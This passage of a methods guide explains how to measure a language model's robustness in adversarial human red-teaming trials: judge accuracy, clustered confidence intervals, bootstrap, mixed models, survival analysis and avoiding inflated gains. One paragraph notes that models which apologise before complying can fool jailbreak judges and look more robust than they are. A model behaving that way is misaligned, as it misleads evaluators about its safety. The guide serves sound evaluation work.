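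Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven automatic judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Automatic judges are most likely to help when the true rate is near 50%, which is rare for a robust model.

For rare failures, it is better to have people check every attempt that the automatic judge flags. In the example, they would read 134 attempts on version A and find 36 real failures, then read 117 on version B and find 18, so the ratio is again two. Both rates are a tenth too low because the judge misses some failures, but the ratio is unaffected if it misses the same share for each version. To check that, the company needs failures from both versions that people found without the judge's help.

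Checking only a sample of the flagged attempts takes less work and gives an estimate of the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged attempts that are real failures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends multiplying the measured rate by the precision, but warns that this doesn't account for failures the judge missed. The company must estimate precision separately for each version. Here it is 27% for version A and 15% for version B, although the judge is equally good at judging both. Multiplying both rates by the same precision would leave the misleading 1.15-fold gain unchanged.

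A judge's true-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on how common failures are, so one estimate can serve both versions if the judge is equally accurate on both. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy differed between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Over the two models together, it caught 56% of failures and wrongly flagged 0.6% of other answers. Correcting with these pooled rates gives failure rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This makes the comparison worse, because it widens the false gap between the models from 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

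Retraining can change how a model words its answers, so it could cause the same problem when two versions of one model are compared. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that some judges reacted to a sentence of refusal and ignored the harmful content after it. Answers like this also fooled a careful human annotator twice. A version that learned to apologise before complying could therefore look more robust than it is.

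*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that the accuracy of automatic judges varied with the model being judged. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. These figures make such judges look worse than they usually are, because the researchers included only answers that a different automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. A company should draw the sample it checks from all the attempts in its own evaluation, separately for each version.

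## Computing the difference and its uncertainty

Once the judges have decided which breaks are real, the company can estimate how much of the measured gain could be due to chance. The 2021 question-answering trial is an example. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports totals for each model but no confidence intervals or results for individual evaluators, so the intervals below are new calculations from those totals.

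### From the published totals to an interval

The confirmed error rate (vMER) was 15.5% for the adversarial-data model and 6.7% for the synthetic-data model, a gap of 8.8 percentage points. If every question were independent, a rate p from n questions would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the gap combines the two:

√(1.28² + 0.87²) = 1.55 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap, so it runs from 5.8 to 11.8 points.

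But the questions came from only 72 people, and questions from the same person tend to have similar results. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.1, close to the 0.09 in the card-drawing data. Evaluators' true success rates would then have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points against the first model and 8 against the second. Multiplying each variance by its design effect gives the last row of this table.

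| | Adversarial-data model | Synthetic-data model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error rate | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Standard error if questions are independent | 1.28 points | 0.87 points |
| Average questions per evaluator | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Design effect | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Standard error with the correlation of 0.1 | 2.18 points | 1.62 points |

The standard error of the gap rises to 2.72 points, and the interval widens to between 3.5 and 14.1 points. The interval still excludes zero, and would include it only if the correlation were above about 0.36.

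The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. For a ratio, the calculation uses logarithms:

ln(15.5/6.7) ± 1.96 × √((2.18/15.5)² + (1.62/6.7)²)

Converted back, the 2.3-fold improvement has an interval from 1.3-fold to fourfold.

The design effect also assumes that every evaluator wrote the same number of questions, but the rules allowed 5 to 50. When the numbers differ, the formula should use Σnᵢ²/Σnᵢ instead of the average, where nᵢ is the number of questions from evaluator i. In the most uneven case, every evaluator writes either 5 or 50 questions, and the interval becomes 1.8 to 15.8 points, which still excludes zero.

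For the gap in mvMER, with the same correlation and equal numbers of questions, the interval is about 3.0 to 14.6 points.

### The other comparisons

| Comparison | Gap in vMER | Interval ignoring evaluators | Interval with the correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and adversarial-data | 5.9 points | 2.0 to 9.8 | −0.9 to 12.7 |
| Adversarial-data and synthetic-data | 8.8 points | 5.8 to 11.8 | 3.5 to 14.1 |
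| Adversarial-data and extended | 6.3 points | 3.1 to 9.5 | 0.6 to 12.0 |
| Extended and synthetic-data | 2.5 points | −0.2 to 5.2 | −2.5 to 7.5 |

The confidence interval for the first gap excludes zero only if the analysis ignores which evaluator produced each result. A correlation of just over 0.06 between results from the same evaluator is enough to make the gap inconclusive. So the trial doesn't establish that the 30,000 human adversarial questions made the model harder for people to break, although they raised its scores on the fixed sets considerably.

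The interval for the last gap includes zero under either assumption, so the extended model's worse result against people may be due to chance. The extended model could still be 7.5 points worse, so this doesn't show that the two models are equally robust.

With individual results, we could estimate the correlation for each model instead of assuming it, since it may differ between models. We could also see how uneven the numbers of questions were, whether a few people found most of the errors, and whether evaluators improved as they went along. Individual results wouldn't help with false successes that the expert let through, or with the trial having tested only one trained copy of each model. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an interval accounts for sampling variation, not systematic mismeasurement.

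### Resampling whole evaluators

When each person's results are available, the simplest method is the *bootstrap*, which treats the pool of evaluators as a stand-in for the population and draws new pools from it. For the 2021 trial, software would draw 40 people at random from the 40 who attacked the adversarial-data model, allowing repeats and keeping all of each person's questions. It would do the same with the 32 who attacked the synthetic-data model, calculate the gap between the two models, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those gaps is the interval. The same steps work for the mvMER, a ratio or the time per success.

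Drawing individual questions would bring back the assumption that they are independent. If evaluators attacked both versions, each draw of a person has to include their results on both.

Ziegler and colleagues used the bootstrap to compute an interval of 24 to 29 minutes per success for their final injury classifier. Contractors spent about equal time on each classifier and broke the other three faster, so at most about 270 of the 1,330 successes were against the final one. Even if all 270 were independent, the interval would be about 23 to 29 minutes, slightly wider than the reported one. So either the contractors differed very little in speed, or the bootstrap didn't resample whole contractors and the interval is too narrow.

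The bootstrap works poorly with few evaluators. Even if their success rates follow a normal distribution, the interval for the difference between two versions is about a tenth too narrow with ten evaluators per version and about a quarter too narrow with five. Resampling can't produce failures that are absent from the data, so if nobody broke one version, every resample will show zero successes for it and the bootstrap will wrongly show no uncertainty in its success rate. Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar warning about their ordinary test set, where the classifiers missed only two or three injuries.

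### Clustered standard errors

A *clustered standard error* gets a similar result from a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for test sets with several questions about each passage. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In a live evaluation, the clusters are evaluators. If evaluator i has eᵢ confirmed errors in nᵢ questions, and N is the total number of questions, the formula is very nearly

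variance of the vMER = Σ(eᵢ − nᵢ × vMER)² / N²

Each term compares a person's errors with the number expected at the pooled rate. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla write ten questions each and find 1, 1 and 4 errors, so the pooled rate is 20% and the expected number is two each. The differences are −1, −1 and 2, their squares add up to 6, and the standard error is √(6/900), or 8.2 points.

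This gives an interval of 20% plus or minus 16 points, which is too narrow because three evaluators provide very little information about how much evaluators vary. The usual small-sample correction raises the standard error to 10 points, and with three clusters the multiplier should be 4.3 instead of 1.96. The corrected interval is plus or minus 43 points, which is too wide to be useful.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that tests based on clustered standard errors can produce far too many false positives in finite samples. They cite simulations in which the most reliable version was usually a *jackknife*, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. If Carla writes 50 questions and finds 21 errors, the corrected formula still gives a standard error of about 10 points, but the jackknife gives 19, because the pooled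 rate drops from 33% to 10% without her. A large difference between the two standard errors is a sign that one person dominates the result.

*Randomisation inference* is another option when evaluators were randomly assigned to versions. The software shuffles the evaluators between the two versions many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. This needs no assumption about how success rates are distributed, but a very small pool allows too few distinct shuffles. With three evaluators per version, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%, and no gap could be significant at the 5% level.

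Researchers disagree about how much data the standard formulas need. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for test sets with many questions, unless the design or the measure is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, the clustered standard error and the bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

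Only one method that Bowyer and colleagues tried worked at every size. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates the average and spread of that distribution together. The spread depends on a number d, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to d = 9. The comparison favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it assumed. When they changed the distributions, it still generally did no worse than the standard formulas. It is probably the safest choice for a pool of 10 or 20 evaluators per version.

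### A model with evaluators and tasks

When evaluators attack a version through several tasks, results cluster by task as well as by person. A *mixed model* can handle both:

log odds of success = baseline + version effect + evaluator effect + task effect

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The statistical model estimates the version effect as a single number. It treats the evaluator and task effects as random draws from two normal distributions and estimates the standard deviation of each. If evaluators respond differently to the change in version, the model for a crossed design also needs a version effect that varies between evaluators.

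NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work by Keller and colleagues, describes what such models add on ordinary test sets. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two kinds of task, table reading and formal logic. Results on a single question were more consistent for table reading than for logic, but they varied more from one table question to another. In a live evaluation, the company could use an equivalent breakdown to decide whether to spend its next $10,000 on evaluators or on tasks.

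Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. With few evaluators, the software may estimate no difference between them, and the analysis then treats their attempts as independent. The estimated size of the effect can also be unstable when nobody breaks one version. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a medical study that ran each case 20 times, used a mixed model with an effect for each case and reported this instability when one condition had a rate of 0% or 100%, although the researchers could still test for a difference.

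Readers may also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In the 2021 trial, the 2.3-fold improvement corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.6. The company can instead use the fitted model to predict a success rate for each version and report those rates.

### Times that end without a success

Some evaluators run out of time or leave before they break the model. Their times are *censored*, meaning the company knows only that a success would have taken longer. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, includes these evaluators in the calculation.

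Suppose five people each have up to four hours. One succeeds after one hour and another after three, one leaves after two hours, and the other two reach the limit. Averaging only the successful times gives two hours, which is far too short. The *Kaplan–Meier* method calculates the chance of still having no success at each point:

- After one hour, one of five people has succeeded, so the chance is 4/5, or 80%.
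- At three hours, three people are still trying and one succeeds, so the chance is 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

The chance of having had no success never falls to 50%, so the median time to a success is more than four hours. The area under this curve gives the average time without a success, up to the four-hour limit: 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.533, or about 3.1 hours. The five people spent 14 hours in total and had two successes, which is seven hours per success, counting the hours of those who did not succeed. Using that figure beyond four hours assumes that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour.

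*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same idea to automated attacks, counting strategies tried instead of hours. It plots the share of goals achieved after each strategy and summarises the curve by the area under it. This area can distinguish two models that attackers break equally often in the end but with very different amounts of effort.

Analysts often compare two versions of a model with a *hazard ratio*. This is the rate at which people who haven't yet broken one version break it, divided by the same rate for the other version. Reporting a single ratio assumes that it stays constant over time. That may be wrong if retraining blocks only the quick tricks, because the new version would then look much stronger in the first hour than in the tenth. The estimate can also depend on the statistical model. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied how soon chatbots become inconsistent under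 attack, and its hazard ratio between high-risk and low-risk conversations ranged from 1.87 to 2.67 across six statistical models.

Survival analysis assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. If evaluators leave because they have run out of ideas, the analysis overestimates how quickly the version breaks. With few evaluators, the end of the curve may depend on one or two people, so the company should show how many were still trying at each point. When one person can succeed several times, the analysis again has to resample or cluster by evaluator.

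### Choices that inflate the gain

None of these methods corrects for choices that the company makes after seeing the results. The most common such choice is to check the gap every few days and stop when it looks good. If two versions are equally robust and the company tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once, instead of 5%. With ten tests, the chance is about 19%. Stopping a trial early because the gap is large also exaggerates real gains.

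The simplest remedy is to fix the number of evaluators in advance. A company that wants the option of stopping early can plan five tests and require a p-value below about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If it has already stopped because of the results it saw, it should at least report that. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that an automated attacker's attacks became 37% to 39% less varied, and it discloses that its stopping time depended on the data and that its intervals are only nominal.

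Individual evaluators can also bias the result by choosing when to stop. If everyone quits after one success, someone who succeeds on 20% of attempts might succeed on the first try and score 100%. Averaged over many such people, the mvMER would be about 40%. For a version with a true rate of 10%, it would be about 26%, so a twofold gain would look like 1.6-fold. The vMER is much less affected because it divides all successes by all attempts. Giving everyone the same number of attempts solves the problem for both measures.

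Dropping weak evaluators after the test can produce a false gain. Suppose 20 people attack each of two equally robust versions and succeed 20% of the time on average. The company then drops the five least successful people on the old version because it decides they weren't really trying. If those five averaged 2%, the other 15 averaged 26%, so the new version, still at 20%, looks 6 points better. Basing exclusions on a practice round, as suggested earlier, avoids this. If the company does drop people afterwards, it should also publish the result with everyone included.

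A company with several measures can also choose which one to base its conclusion on. In the 2021 trial, that choice could have decided the conclusion for the human adversarial questions. If the analysis ignores evaluators, the interval for the gap in vMER excludes zero, but the gap in mvMER is only 3.1 points and its interval, about −0.9 to 7.1, includes zero. A company should name its main measure before the trial and report the others beside it.

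With four models there are also six pairs to compare. If all four were equally robust, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one pair differing significantly at the 5% level. *Holm's method* corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5%/6, the next below 5%/5, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that comparison and all later ones count as inconclusive.

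With the assumed correlation of 0.1, three of the six comparisons in the 2021 trial pass, including the main one between the adversarial-data and synthetic-data models. The comparison between the adversarial-data and extended models doesn't pass. Its p-value of 3.1% would be significant alone, but as the fourth smallest of the six it has to be below 1.7%. A company can mostly avoid these stricter thresholds by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

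*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. Its guidelines are for trials of how AI affects people's performance, but the same reasoning applies here. The main 2021 comparison would meet this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.1%. If the numbers of questions were as uneven as the rules allowed, the p-value would be about 1.3%, which is above the threshold.

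### What to publish

A reader who wants the result for a different number of evaluators needs to know how much they varied. If S is the standard deviation of the evaluators' measured success rates on one version, and n is the number of evaluators in the new pool, then

standard error of the gap = √(S_A²/n_A + S_B²/n_B)

With the assumed correlation, S is about 13.8 points for the adversarial-data model and 9.2 for the synthetic-data model. The same 8.8-point gap would have an interval of −1.5 to 19.1 points with ten evaluators per model and 6.9 to 10.7 points with 300.

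The any-success measure requires knowing how many people succeeded. If 6 of 40 evaluators broke a model, a random ten of the 40 would include at least one of the six 85% of the time. For a pool larger than 40, the reader needs a model of how success rates vary. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a beta distribution to AI systems' successes on each task, and its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked results based on 80. Such a model may fit less well for people who learn as they go.

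The raw data matter more than the summary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. The data should be in a form that ordinary software can read. *evalci* (2026), for example, is a free library for clustered and paired comparisons that works from a table of individual items instead of two overall scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks researchers to explain how they chose the sample size and handled multiple comparisons and early stopping. For an adversarial human evaluation, a useful report would include:

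- a table with one row per attempt, giving the version, anonymous codes for the evaluator and the task, the order, the time spent and the judge's decision;
- the number of evaluators beside the number of attempts, for every rate;
- the standard deviation between evaluators and the intraclass correlation, separately for each version;
- the number of evaluators who succeeded at least once, and the time at which each of the others stopped;
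- the gap and the ratio, with intervals and the method used to calculate them;
- the planned number of evaluators, the stopping rule, and how often anyone looked at the gap before the end;
- every measure and comparison the company tried, with the main one marked and the date on which it was chosen;
- the results with and without each exclusion;
- the code for the analysis.
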